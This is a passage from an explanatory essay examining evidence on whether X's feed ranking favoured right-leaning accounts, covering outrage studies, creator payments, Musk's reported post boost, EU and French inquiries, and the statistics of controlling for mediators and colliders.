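The best-known evidence that likes and shares change how people post is *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, published by William Brady and colleagues in 2021. They studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Experiments with 240 people supported this. Users also copied the tone of those around them, and likes and shares made less difference in networks where outrage was already common.

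*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) did not find the same response in 110 million messages from Parler, a social network popular with the American right. The number of upvotes a person received for a hateful post had no detectable effect on whether their next post was toxic. For comments, more upvotes made toxicity very slightly less likely. Over periods of three or six months, people who received more approval tended to be more toxic, but the same person did not become more toxic when their approval rose.

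The two results may be compatible. Hateful posts differ from moral outrage, and if hostility was already normal on Parler, its users may have needed no encouragement. Even so, the Parler data show how easily one could mistake a difference between people for learning, since someone who is both hostile and popular may have been hostile before becoming popular.

The evidence for politicians is indirect. Bilotta and colleagues studied tweets by three presidents and found that blame was linked to more retweets for Trump and Biden but made little difference for Obama. This doesn't show whether the extra retweets led Trump or Biden to blame others more often. To test for that kind of effect, researchers would need to check whether members of Congress whose attacks did unusually well went on to attack more.

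Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, the same year Trump won the presidency. Either could explain a jump in anger that year, so timing does not help much to identify the cause.

Ranking cannot be the only reason politicians changed how they communicate, because their language also changed where no algorithm ranks it. Bilotta and colleagues ran their model on the email newsletters that members of Congress send to constituents. The share of sentences assigning credit or blame rose by 50% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans, with much of the increase around the 2016 election. Anger in congressional floor speeches has also reached its highest level in a century and a half, according to *The Rise of Anger*. Ranking may still have added to the change on Twitter, where the share of sentences assigning credit or blame more than doubled. *Divisive political rhetoric and the pursuit of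 celebrity by politicians* (2026) also found that personal attacks are three times as common on social media as elsewhere.

### Payments to creators on X

Since the summer of 2023, X has also rewarded popular posts with money. Only subscribers to X Premium, formerly Twitter Blue, can earn it, and X has changed the basis for payment three times.

| From | What earned money |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Ads that verified users saw among the replies to a post |
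| 8 November 2024 | Likes, replies and reposts by Premium subscribers |
| January 2026 | Views by Premium subscribers in the home feed |
| 8 September 2026 | Unique views of original posts by Premium subscribers in the home feed |

The first rule, described in MediaPost's *X Ends Ad-Revenue Share For Creators, Focuses On Premium User Payouts*, gave creators a reason to start arguments, because people saw the ads only if they opened the replies. Social Media Today noted that the scheme pushed creators to prompt as many replies as possible, and that the second rule did little to change this. Under both rules, a provocative post could earn its creator money through the replies themselves and through the extra reach that the ranking gave to posts predicted to get replies.

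X stopped paying creators directly for replies in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X doubles creator revenue pool*. At the same time, it more than doubled the money available, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026). Since then, creators have earned money when X shows their posts to subscribers in the home feed, so their income depends closely on ranking. If ranking favours agitating posts, those posts still earn more, even though X no longer pays directly for replies.

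X has tried to limit some of the results. In March 2026, it proposed to stop rewarding creators for posts about other countries' politics, but Musk dropped the plan after some of his favourite users complained, Social Media Today reports. In April, X cut payments for clickbait, which TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) blames partly on X's own scheme. The current rules, set out in X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, exclude misleading posts, copied material and accounts that repeatedly ask for likes or replies, but not posts that provoke people. Political and government organisations cannot join the scheme, though individual commentators can.

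There appears to be no study of how these payments have affected what people post on X. Research on Chinese platforms suggests that money can change what people write about and how much they write. When a Chinese website began giving bloggers half of its advertising revenue in 2007, the share of popular content on participants' blogs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to other blogs. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* traces about half of that increase to posts about the stock market, celebrities and salacious material. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, paying for notes that correct misinformation brought in more contributors and more notes, but each note drew less engagement than expected, according to *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026).

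Payments began after Twitter's 2020 experiment and the February 2023 feeds, so they cannot explain the gap in either, but they could have contributed to the gaps in 2024. If the right still had more subscribers than the left when payments began, and more agitating ones, the money would have gone disproportionately to agitating accounts on the right.

### Adapting, joining and leaving

Ranking could make the posts on a platform more agitating by leading people to change how they write, agitating users to join or stay, or calm users to leave.

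The best-supported explanation for the rise in angry tweets is that individual users became angrier. Algan and colleagues estimated that this accounted for about 80% of the rise, and changes in who was posting for about 20%. The 2026 version of their research reports a much smaller overall rise for voters, 35% between 2013 and 2025, so the split may have changed too. More importantly, the split doesn't explain why users became angrier. The studies of likes and shares address the cause, but their findings conflict.

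There is some indirect evidence for agitating users joining or staying. In *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, Barrie (2022) collected about 4.9 million tweets from politically contentious accounts that had bought verification in November 2022. Engagement with their posts rose after Musk took over, but did not rise further once they were verified. Barrie attributes the increase to sympathetic users becoming more active. A friendlier audience gives such accounts a reason to stay, but here the change of owner seems enough to explain that audience without a change in ranking.

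*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) links this route to the feed more directly. In a large experiment in India that changed what users saw, people shared fewer toxic posts. According to the study's model, most of the fall came from users with a taste for toxic content becoming less active, and less of it from people changing their habits. This suggests a feed can keep such users on a platform by giving them what they want. But the experiment measured what people shared, which may differ from what they write themselves.

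Nobody seems to have shown that ranking drives calm accounts away, though they would have a reason to leave, since news outlets and other official accounts lost much of their reach in the ranked feed. X's users wrote about 350 million posts a day in 2026, down from 500 million in 2023, according to Social Media Today, but those totals do not show who stopped posting. Calm users leaving and angry users arriving could each account for some of the 20% that Algan and colleagues attribute to changes in who was posting.

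### When ranking changes behaviour

None of these routes creates a political gap if both sides start out alike and respond alike, but a small initial difference can grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of left-leaning posts and 15% of right-leaning posts are agitating, and that the rewards from ranking lead each side to double its share. The shares become 20% and 30%, so the gap grows from five percentage points to ten. If each side instead added ten points, both would become more agitating, but the gap would stay at five.

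In the first case, right-leaning accounts would have gained more because of how they posted, but ranking would have produced half of the difference in posting between the two sides. A regression that compares accounts with equal shares of agitating posts would attribute the whole advantage to behaviour, because it holds each account's current behaviour fixed. The algorithm would affect the gap by changing how accounts post, so behaviour and the algorithm would not be alternative causes.

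How far this applies to X is unknown. The network differences seen in 2010 came before ranking, and shifts in how much politicians blame others follow elections, so at least some of the behaviour has other causes. Ranking is harder to rule out as a contributing cause for commentators and activists, who depend on reach for an audience and, since 2023, sometimes for an income.

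## Does attention from the platform's owner count as account behaviour?

A reply or repost from Elon Musk was the strongest positive predictor of an account's reach in the regression by Efstratiou and colleagues. They argue that right-leaning accounts gained from ranking partly because they were close to Musk, and not because ranking favoured their politics. But Musk decides which accounts get his attention, even when they seek it. He also controls the ranking system and reportedly had engineers change it so that more people saw his posts. His attention is therefore better treated as a cause of the political gap separate from posting habits such as agitation.

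### Seeking attention and receiving it

Musk's attention arguably counts as account behaviour because anyone can reply to him, mention him or write about subjects he likes. On this view, an account that gets a reply from him has earned its extra reach, and a left-leaning account could do the same. Efstratiou and colleagues warn that the apparent reward may encourage users to compete for his attention.

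The case against counting Musk's attention as account behaviour is that he did not spread it evenly. The table compares the number of accounts he replied to or reposted with the number expected if he had treated the three groups alike.

| Accounts | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 55 | 28 |
| Neutral | 115 | 90 |
| Right-leaning | 48 | 99 |

A difference this large would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.001). Musk's tendency to choose agitating accounts can't fully explain it, because left-leaning accounts were more agitating than neutral ones, yet a smaller share of them heard from him.

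Some of the imbalance may come from how accounts are labelled. An account's political label depends on who follows it, and a reply from Musk could bring it followers from his audience. If those followers lean right, a neutral account could be labelled right-leaning because Musk replied to it.

The data also cover only Musk's side of the exchange. To separate his choices from the accounts' efforts, researchers would need to know how often each account tried to reach him. Suppose left- and right-leaning accounts each address him 10,000 times, and he answers the left 10 times and the right 50 times. The difference then comes from his choices or from what the accounts wrote to him. If the right instead addresses him five times as often and he answers both sides at the same rate, the difference comes from how often each side addressed him.

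If Musk did choose accounts for their politics, controlling for his attention removes part of the bias that the study set out to test. The same problem arises when controlling for any step between an account's politics and its reach. Two accounts that posted identically could get different amounts of attention from Musk, so right-leaning accounts may have gained partly for reasons other than their behaviour. This could happen without any preference for the right in the ranking code, and one could argue that it isn't platform bias, because a celebrity may reply to anyone they like. But unlike other celebrities, Musk could decide how many people saw his replies.

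### The boost to Musk's posts

Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer on 14 February 2023 that Twitter's engineers had built a system to promote only Musk's posts. Their article, *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, draws on interviews and internal documents.

The trigger was the Super Bowl two days earlier. President Biden's post supporting the Philadelphia Eagles got nearly 29 million impressions (appearances on users' screens). A similar post from Musk got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to question his staff, and about 80 people worked on the problem. His deputies had told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it.

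Platformer reported that by the afternoon of Monday 13 February, Twitter had exempted Musk's posts from the filters that normally help decide what people see. It had also multiplied their scores by 1,000, enough to rank them above everyone else's. A rule that stops one account from flooding the feed no longer applied to him. People who opened the app that day found a dozen or more of his posts and replies, even if they did not follow him. By Tuesday the multiplier was below 1,000, but his posts were still boosted. Platformer did not report whether or when the boost ended.

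Musk called the report "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the employee he believed was behind it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). Yet he had asked users to be patient while the company made "adjustments" to the algorithm, and had posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter". His posts are strong evidence that something had changed, but they do not confirm the factor of 1,000.

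Some engineers thought there was a fault to fix. By some internal estimates, Musk's posts were appearing about half as often as they should have. Others suspected his reach had fallen because so many people had blocked or muted him.

The report describes Musk's frustration with his own numbers as the motive, and nothing in it suggests that Twitter boosted other right-leaning accounts. But Efstratiou and colleagues classify Musk's account as right-leaning, so any boost to it adds to the right's raw gain.

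### Musk as the centre of the network

The controlled study's feeds covered 17 days, and the reported change came on the third. The researchers do not give separate results for the days before and after the change.

Musk would have been prominent without the boost. In the chronological feeds, he had 94 viewers, and the US president's official account came second with 74. In the ranked feeds, he had 179 viewers to that account's 68. The boost probably contributed to this larger lead, but other accounts made similar proportional gains without any known special treatment. Jack Posobiec's audience, for instance, doubled from 31 to 63.

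The effect on the study's measure of concentration is more serious. This measure rises when one account is seen much more widely than the rest, and it was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the ranked ones. Efstratiou and colleagues attribute much of the increase to Musk, but he may account for all of it. Without him, the most widely seen account reached slightly fewer participants in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, so by this measure the ranked feeds would probably look no more concentrated. The result may therefore reflect an order that Musk gave that week rather than how ranking works in general. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* provides some later evidence of concentration, having found that X's recommendations in late 2024 favoured a small number of very popular users.

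The boost is less of a problem for the finding that Musk's replies helped other accounts, because it applied to his posts, not to the accounts he replied to. Also, 108 of the 123 days over which the researchers counted his replies and reposts came before the change.

The finding also does not simply reflect people seeing an account's post above Musk's reply. The study did not count an account as seen if its post appeared only because someone had replied to it. Reposts did count, but they made up only about 6% of his contacts, so most of the estimated gain must have another source. People may have discovered accounts through Musk and then engaged with them, or he may have replied mainly to accounts that were already becoming popular.

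### How one reply could help many accounts

Musk had nearly 129 million followers in February 2023. When he replies to a little-known account, some people who see the reply open the conversation, like the original post or follow its author. Twitter's models took past responses to an author into account, so these reactions could raise the scores of the account's later posts, including ones Musk never sees, and bring those posts to people who do not follow him.

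An account that benefits from Musk's attention can pass on some of that benefit by replying to or reposting its allies. Efstratiou and colleagues acknowledge that if Musk mostly noticed agitating, right-leaning accounts, and these accounts mostly noticed others like themselves, the benefit could spread among them. They could not measure this because they had the feeds of only a sample of users, not the whole network.

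The study's yes-or-no measure of contact with Musk treats an account that received one reply in November the same as an account that received dozens in February. It also puts every account that benefited only indirectly into the group that had no contact with him.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 100 accounts. Musk replies to 20 on the right, which gain three viewers each. Those 20 repost 30 other accounts on the right, which gain one viewer each. No other account on either side gains any. The right is ahead by an average of 0.9 viewers per account, all because of Musk's replies.

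Among accounts that Musk did not reply to, the right would still be ahead by about 0.4 viewers per account (30 viewers shared among 80 accounts). This gap would look like an advantage for right-wing views or for some unmeasured behaviour. If the 30 allies were also unusually agitating, a regression might attribute the advantage to their tone instead.

In the real data, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones once the controls were included, which is some evidence against a large indirect benefit that went only to the right. But the regression also controlled for agitation, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

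Dated records of Musk's replies would be more informative than a yes-or-no measure of whether he replied. If an account's reach was steady for weeks and jumped after his first reply, his attention probably caused the increase. If its reach was already climbing, he may only have noticed an account that was doing well.

### Engagement after July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined whether X began promoting Musk's posts more around that date. They compared his account with other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October 2024.

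They first looked for a lasting shift in Musk's figures by keeping a running total of how far each value lay above or below the average. They found a change around the date of the endorsement. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The final column, calculated from their percentages, shows how much more Musk's figures grew than those of the other accounts. For views, it is 2.38 ÷ 1.57 − 1.

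| Per post | Increase for Musk | Increase for other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 52% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 34% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 24% |

The second part of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the Republican-leaning accounts already had more views before July and gained a further 952,300 views afterwards. Reposts did not differ significantly between the two groups before or after July.

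View counts depend on ranking, but also on how many people are using X and what they want to read. A difference-in-differences analysis assumes that the two groups would have changed by similar amounts if nobody had intervened. That is hard to believe here, because Musk's endorsement was major news and the attempt on Trump's life probably drew many of Trump's supporters to the platform. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the working paper never mentions the attempt. The researchers discuss it in a later article.

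Demand seems to have played a part. Musk's reposts and likes grew faster than his views, so each view brought more reactions than before. If X had merely pushed his posts at people with little interest in them, we would expect reactions per view to fall. But a ranking change that showed his posts to more of his admirers could also have raised both views and reactions per view.

The comparison between the parties is weaker still, because it rests on ten accounts of different kinds. The Democratic-leaning accounts belonged to politicians, such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Republican-leaning ones belonged to Donald Trump Jr. and commentators, including Tucker Carlson, Ben Shapiro and Libs of TikTok, according to Pixel Envy and heise's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date*. Commentators may gain more than legislators from a dramatic news event,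 whatever their party.

Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody without access to X's systems can be sure whether the company changed its ranking. The published code was no help, because X had not updated it since July 2023, according to Pixel Envy. Recordings of the same users' ranked and chronological feeds from before and after 13 July would have allowed a better test. If Musk's share had risen only in the ranked feed, a surge of new visitors could not easily have explained the rise, though the ranking system might still have been responding to greater interest in him.

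*Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), a larger analysis of view counts, covers posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. It found no systematic change in visibility according to political views, but did find differences between individual accounts, including those of Trump and Kamala Harris. This fits special treatment of particular accounts better than a general bonus for one side. The differences could also reflect audience demand, which view counts cannot separate from special treatment.

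### Official inquiries

French prosecutors are conducting the most direct inquiry into whether X manipulated its ranking. They began investigating in early 2025 after members of parliament complained, according to Morales's *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (2026). French police and Europol searched the company's Paris office on 3 February 2026. The alleged offences include boosting engagement with far-right extremist content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which cites Deutsche Welle.

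Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, the Paris prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges had taken over the case, which covers alleged abuse of algorithms and suspected offences involving sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. The office asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). This would make them suspects but would not establish guilt. Musk had denied the original accusations and called the case politically motivated.

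In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026). In October, the French foreign minister accused Musk of using X to run harassment campaigns against European leaders (Daily Sabah, *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling*, 2026). The minister's statement was a political accusation about how Musk uses the platform, not a finding that he had altered its ranking.

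The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It extended the part on recommender systems in January 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The extension covers all the systemic risks these systems create, including those from X's switch to Grok-based ranking, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

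In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the law through deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers, according to IT-Online. The decision did not concern political ranking. In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

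On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, still treated the Commission's Grok investigation as an open test of the law. Neither the Commission nor the French authorities appear to have found that X changed its ranking to help one political side. Even a ruling against X on its recommender systems might not settle whether it did, because the EU investigation examines whether the company assessed and reduced risks, and X could have failed to do so without intending to favour anyone.

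## If the gap disappears under controls, is there no political bias?

There can still be political bias. A gap disappears under controls when the characteristics that researchers measured account for it, which can happen even if a platform favours one side on purpose. For instance, if an owner boosts accounts because he likes their politics, a regression that controls for the boost will find no gap. Interpreting an adjusted gap of zero requires knowing why one side has more of what ranking rewards, and deciding whether a rule that treats everyone alike but helps one side more counts as bias.

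### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether controlling for a variable improves an estimate depends on how that variable is related to the cause and the outcome. A confounder affects both. For example, being a news organisation can give an account a left-leaning audience, and therefore a left label. It also leads the account to post many links, which was associated with lost reach on Twitter. Unless researchers control for account type, a loss of reach among news outlets will look like a loss of reach on the left.

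If people's right-wing views lead them to write more agitating posts, and ranking favours such posts, then agitation is a mediator, a step between the cause (their politics) and the outcome (their reach). Controlling for agitation removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) call such a variable a "bad control" for estimating the whole effect, in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*.

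A collider is a common effect of two things, and controlling for it can create a link between them that doesn't otherwise exist. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other.

Elon Musk's attention could be a collider if he tends to notice both right-leaning accounts and accounts that are already becoming popular. Suppose each side has 100 accounts, and 20 of them are taking off and gain five viewers each. Musk replies to all 40 of these and to 20 other right-leaning accounts, but his replies have no effect. Both sides gain an average of one viewer per account, so there is no gap. But among the accounts he replied to, those on the left gain five viewers each and those on the right average only 2.5,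 because half of the right-leaning ones are not taking off. A regression that controlled for his replies would put the right about 0.7 viewers behind. In real data, the same mechanism could hide an advantage for the right.

Agitation might also be a confounder. Efstratiou and colleagues based political labels on who followed an account, and an agitating account may attract right-leaning followers whatever its author believes. In that case, agitation would affect both the label and the account's reach, and researchers should control for it. The regression cannot show whether agitation is a confounder or a mediator. Both can produce the same correlations and call for the same statistical test, as Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*. To tell them apart, researchers would need other evidence,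 such as whether an account's tone changed before or after its audience did.

Another risk is controlling for a consequence of the outcome, which Cinelli and colleagues also class as a bad control. The Twitter study's measure of agitation has this problem to some extent, because the researchers calculated it partly from posts that the ranking algorithm had selected.

### Total and direct effects

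The total effect of political stance on reach covers everything that follows from that stance, including any influence on how people post. The direct effect is the difference stance makes when everything else stays the same.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the distinction with lawsuits over hiring. Race or sex may affect applicants' qualifications, and qualifications affect who gets the job, but these cases are decided on the direct effect of race or sex on hiring. In one ruling that Pearl quotes, the question is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

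For ranking, the two effects are:

total effect = average gain if all accounts leaned right − average gain if all accounts leaned left

direct effect = average gain if all accounts leaned right but posted as they would have on the left − average gain if all accounts leaned left

Holding posting style constant removes any effect that political stance has on reach through style, so at most it gives an estimate of the direct effect. Even that requires researchers to account for anything that affects both style and reach. For example, a professional social media team might write more provocative posts and also publish them at better times. The estimate would also include any effect of stance through steps that nobody measured, such as how often opponents reply.

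The direct and indirect effects can work in opposite directions. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which can cause clots too. Something similar may have happened to left-leaning accounts on Twitter. They posted more agitating content than neutral accounts, which should have helped them, so their tone may have masked part of a direct disadvantage.

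The direct effect of political leaning can also vary with posting style. For example, ranking might treat calm accounts on both sides alike but reward agitation more on the right. Efstratiou and colleagues found a hint of this in their exploratory analysis, where agitating but not very political accounts on the right did best. A single coefficient for political leaning averages over such differences.

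### Two worlds with the same adjusted gap

Two imaginary worlds each have 100 accounts on the left and 100 on the right. In the agitation world, ranking brings every agitating account eight extra viewers, and more of these accounts are on the right. In the owner world, ranking ignores how people post, but the owner has engineers give 25 accounts eight extra viewers each because he likes their right-wing politics.

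| | Agitation world | Owner world |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate variable | Agitating posts | Owner's boost |
| Right-leaning accounts that have it | 40 | 25 |
| Left-leaning accounts that have it | 15 | 0 |
| Average gain on the right | 3.2 viewers | 2.0 viewers |
| Average gain on the left | 1.2 viewers | 0 viewers |
| **Raw gap** | **2.0 viewers** | **2.0 viewers** |
| Gap among accounts without it | 0 | 0 |
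| **Adjusted gap** | **0** | **0** |

In both worlds, a regression that includes the intermediate variable gives a coefficient of zero for political leaning and eight for that variable. We therefore can't tell from the adjusted gap whether the algorithm rewards agitation uniformly or an owner is rewarding his political allies.

A researcher who measured both the accounts' agitation and the boost the platform's owner gave them could tell which brought the extra viewers. But the owner might keep the boost secret. Even with a complete list of boosted accounts, the regression would not show why he chose them, because the results would be the same whether he liked their politics or their jokes.

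*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) separates the paths from a characteristic to an outcome. It counts an effect along the direct path as direct discrimination, and one through a "redlining" attribute as indirect discrimination. The term comes from lenders who refused loans in certain neighbourhoods, where an address could stand in for race. The paper treats effects through other attributes as explainable.

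Under this scheme, the owner's list would be a redlining attribute, because it stands in for politics. Agitation might be an explainable one. You can't sort the variables into these groups with statistics alone. Someone has to judge how each one came about and whether it is a fair basis for the decision.

### Errors in measuring agitation

An adjusted gap of zero can also result from biased labels. If a language model rates right-wing posts as more agitating than equivalent left-wing ones, its agitation label partly measures stance. Controlling for that label would then remove some of the direct effect of stance that researchers want to find.

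Language models respond to party names. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models the same 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration, once without a party name and once with the name of each of four parties. The far-right Freedom Party's name made the models 17.2 percentage points more likely to label a statement negative, and the Greens' name made them 13.9 points more likely to label it positive. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders had responded only to these two parties' names, but the models also responded to the names of the two centrist parties.

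That test covered views on immigration, not agitation, and did not include Gemini, the model Efstratiou and colleagues used. Gemini also received only the text of each post, without the author's politics. But posts often name politicians or parties, and the prompt asked whether a tweet was "stirring up conflict" without defining the phrase. Researchers could test for bias by swapping the names in a sample of posts and checking whether the labels change.

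People on the two sides also object to different things. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a survey of 3,057 people in which Democrats were more likely to say they would block users for false, nasty or racist content, and Republicans for "woke" content. There may be no measure of provocation that both sides would accept. The choice of measure could also change which side looks worse, since Chang and colleagues found that the political posts liberals shared were more toxic according to a standard classifier.

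Random mistakes, by contrast, leave part of the gap in place. Suppose a model in the agitation world correctly labels 80% of agitating accounts and 80% of calm ones. It flags 44 accounts on the right as agitating, 32 of them correctly, and 29 on the left, 12 of them correctly. Flagged accounts therefore gain an average of 5.8 viewers on the right and 3.3 on the left. A regression that controlled for this label would still find a gap of about 1.4 viewers, although stance has no direct effect in this world.

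Zoh and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that more of this false association remains when the control is less reliable. A larger sample does not remove it, and makes any gap easier to detect, including one that exists only because of measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the false positive rate could approach 100% when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable. A gap that remains after controls therefore does not prove stance-based bias either.

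The choice of reference group can affect which result a paper emphasises, even though the estimates stay the same. Efstratiou and colleagues used neutral accounts as the reference group and stressed that the right's gains had disappeared under controls. With the same results, they could have stressed that the left was still behind.

### Controls that hide discrimination

Researchers who study discrimination use the term "included-variable bias" for the problem of controlling for too much. The better-known counterpart is omitted-variable bias, which comes from leaving out a relevant variable.

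Griggs v. Duke Power, a US Supreme Court case from 1971, shows how controls can hide harm. Duke Power used high-school diplomas and test scores to decide who could have its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, although they did not measure whether someone could do the work. A regression that controlled for diplomas and test scores might have found that the company treated workers of different races alike, even though the requirements themselves caused the harm at issue in the case.

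*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) measures this problem in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table shows how the disparity changes with the controls.

| Controls | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white ones |
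|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times as high |
| Everything officers recorded before the frisk, with minor exceptions | About 1.2 times as high |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About twice as high |

Controlling for nearly everything reduced the disparity because some of the recorded details, such as "furtive movements", were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. The purpose of a frisk is to find weapons, so for the last row the researchers used all the recorded details to estimate how likely each person was to be carrying one, then compared people with the same estimated risk.

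They also created artificial data in which officers ignored race. When they controlled for all the details, the disparity almost vanished, which correctly showed that race had no direct effect. Yet, as in the agitation world, a rule that ignored group membership still produced unequal results. Black and Hispanic pedestrians had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed.

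Applying this method to a ranked feed requires deciding what the ranking is for. Agitation may be relevant if the purpose is to maximise engagement, because it provokes replies, but it may be less relevant, like furtive movements, if the purpose is to show people what they want to see. Participants in the study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues were less keen to see the political posts in their ranked feeds than those in their chronological feeds.

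Those participants rated individual posts, so researchers could use the data to compare left- and right-leaning posts that readers were equally keen to see. If the right-leaning posts still appeared more often in the ranked feed, ranking would be helping the right more than readers' wishes could justify. That gap among equally wanted posts might exist even if it disappeared when researchers controlled for tone.

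The policing study also tested how much an unrecorded factor could have affected its results. The disparities would have remained even if such a factor had tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. A similar test on the Twitter data would show how large an effect an unmeasured characteristic, such as posting frequency, would need to have to explain the left's remaining loss.

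### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone treats people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which a uniform rule harms one group more without good reason. The employment law applied in Griggs covers characteristics such as race and sex, not political views, but disagreements about whether X's ranking is biased are often about which of these standards to apply.

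The best argument for judging a platform only by how it treats accounts is that equal outcomes can require it to treat the same conduct differently, or different conduct the same. In the agitation world, the platform could equalise the two sides' average gains by giving agitating accounts on the right three viewers each instead of eight, since 40 × 3 = 15 × 8. An agitating account on the left would then gain five more viewers than one on the right that posted in the same way, so the platform would have introduced bias based on stance. It might also have to revise the figures after each election, because American politicians assign more blame when their party is out of power.

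The best argument for judging outcomes is that the company chose to reward agitation and could foresee the political effects. It decides how much weight to give a predicted reply and whether an angry reply counts as a sign of interest. It can also check which side gains, as Twitter apparently did when it tested changes to its product. If the company knows that a reward helps one side and keeps it anyway, it shares responsibility for the result. The court took a similar view in Griggs, holding that good intentions do not excuse "built-in headwinds" that work against minorities and have nothing to do with ability to do the job. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* quotes the passage.

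This argument does not require different rules for each side, since the platform could reduce the reward for everyone. In the agitation world, cutting the reward from eight viewers to two would shrink the gap from two viewers to half a viewer, and accounts that posted the same way would still do equally well.

Whether a platform should keep rewarding a behaviour depends on what the reward achieves. Few people would want a platform to drop a spam filter because one party's supporters sent more spam. Rewarding agitation is harder to defend if readers don't want to see it. But such a reward would help whichever side was more agitating at the time. That differs from a rule that always helped the right, even if both produced the same gap in a particular month.

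### Suspensions after the 2020 election

In a similar dispute about suspended accounts, the political sides are reversed. Republicans have long complained that social media companies punish conservatives more often. In *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) describes research in *Nature* with four colleagues that confirmed this difference on Twitter but offered another explanation.

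Researchers sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the US election in October 2020. Half had used a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would probably have led to more suspensions on the right.

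The main objection is that "misinformation" is a subjective category, which moderators could use as cover for punishing opinions they dislike. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* raises this objection and explains how the researchers addressed it. They used professional fact-checkers and also had a politically balanced group of 970 Americans rate how trustworthy the news sites were. The Trump group still shared more low-quality links, even when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings.

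In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found a similar difference without using fact-checkers. They studied Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts when a diverse group of users agrees on them. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

These checks are stronger than Efstratiou and colleagues' check for agitation, which relied on one person's judgement. Future studies could ask people from both parties which posts stir up conflict, then test whether the results hold with each party's ratings alone.

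However, better ratings do not settle whether the suspensions were politically biased. According to Reason, it is not known why the accounts were suspended. The research shows that a neutral policy could have produced the disparity, but not that it did, and Mosleh says the analysis does not rule out bias. People may also agree that a website is unreliable but disagree about whether someone should lose an account for linking to it.

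Anyone who accepts that unequal suspensions do not prove bias against the right should also accept that unequal amplification does not prove bias in its favour. But a company that suspends people for spreading falsehoods is trying to reduce harm, while one that rewards agitation may be encouraging it.

### How to identify a direct effect of stance

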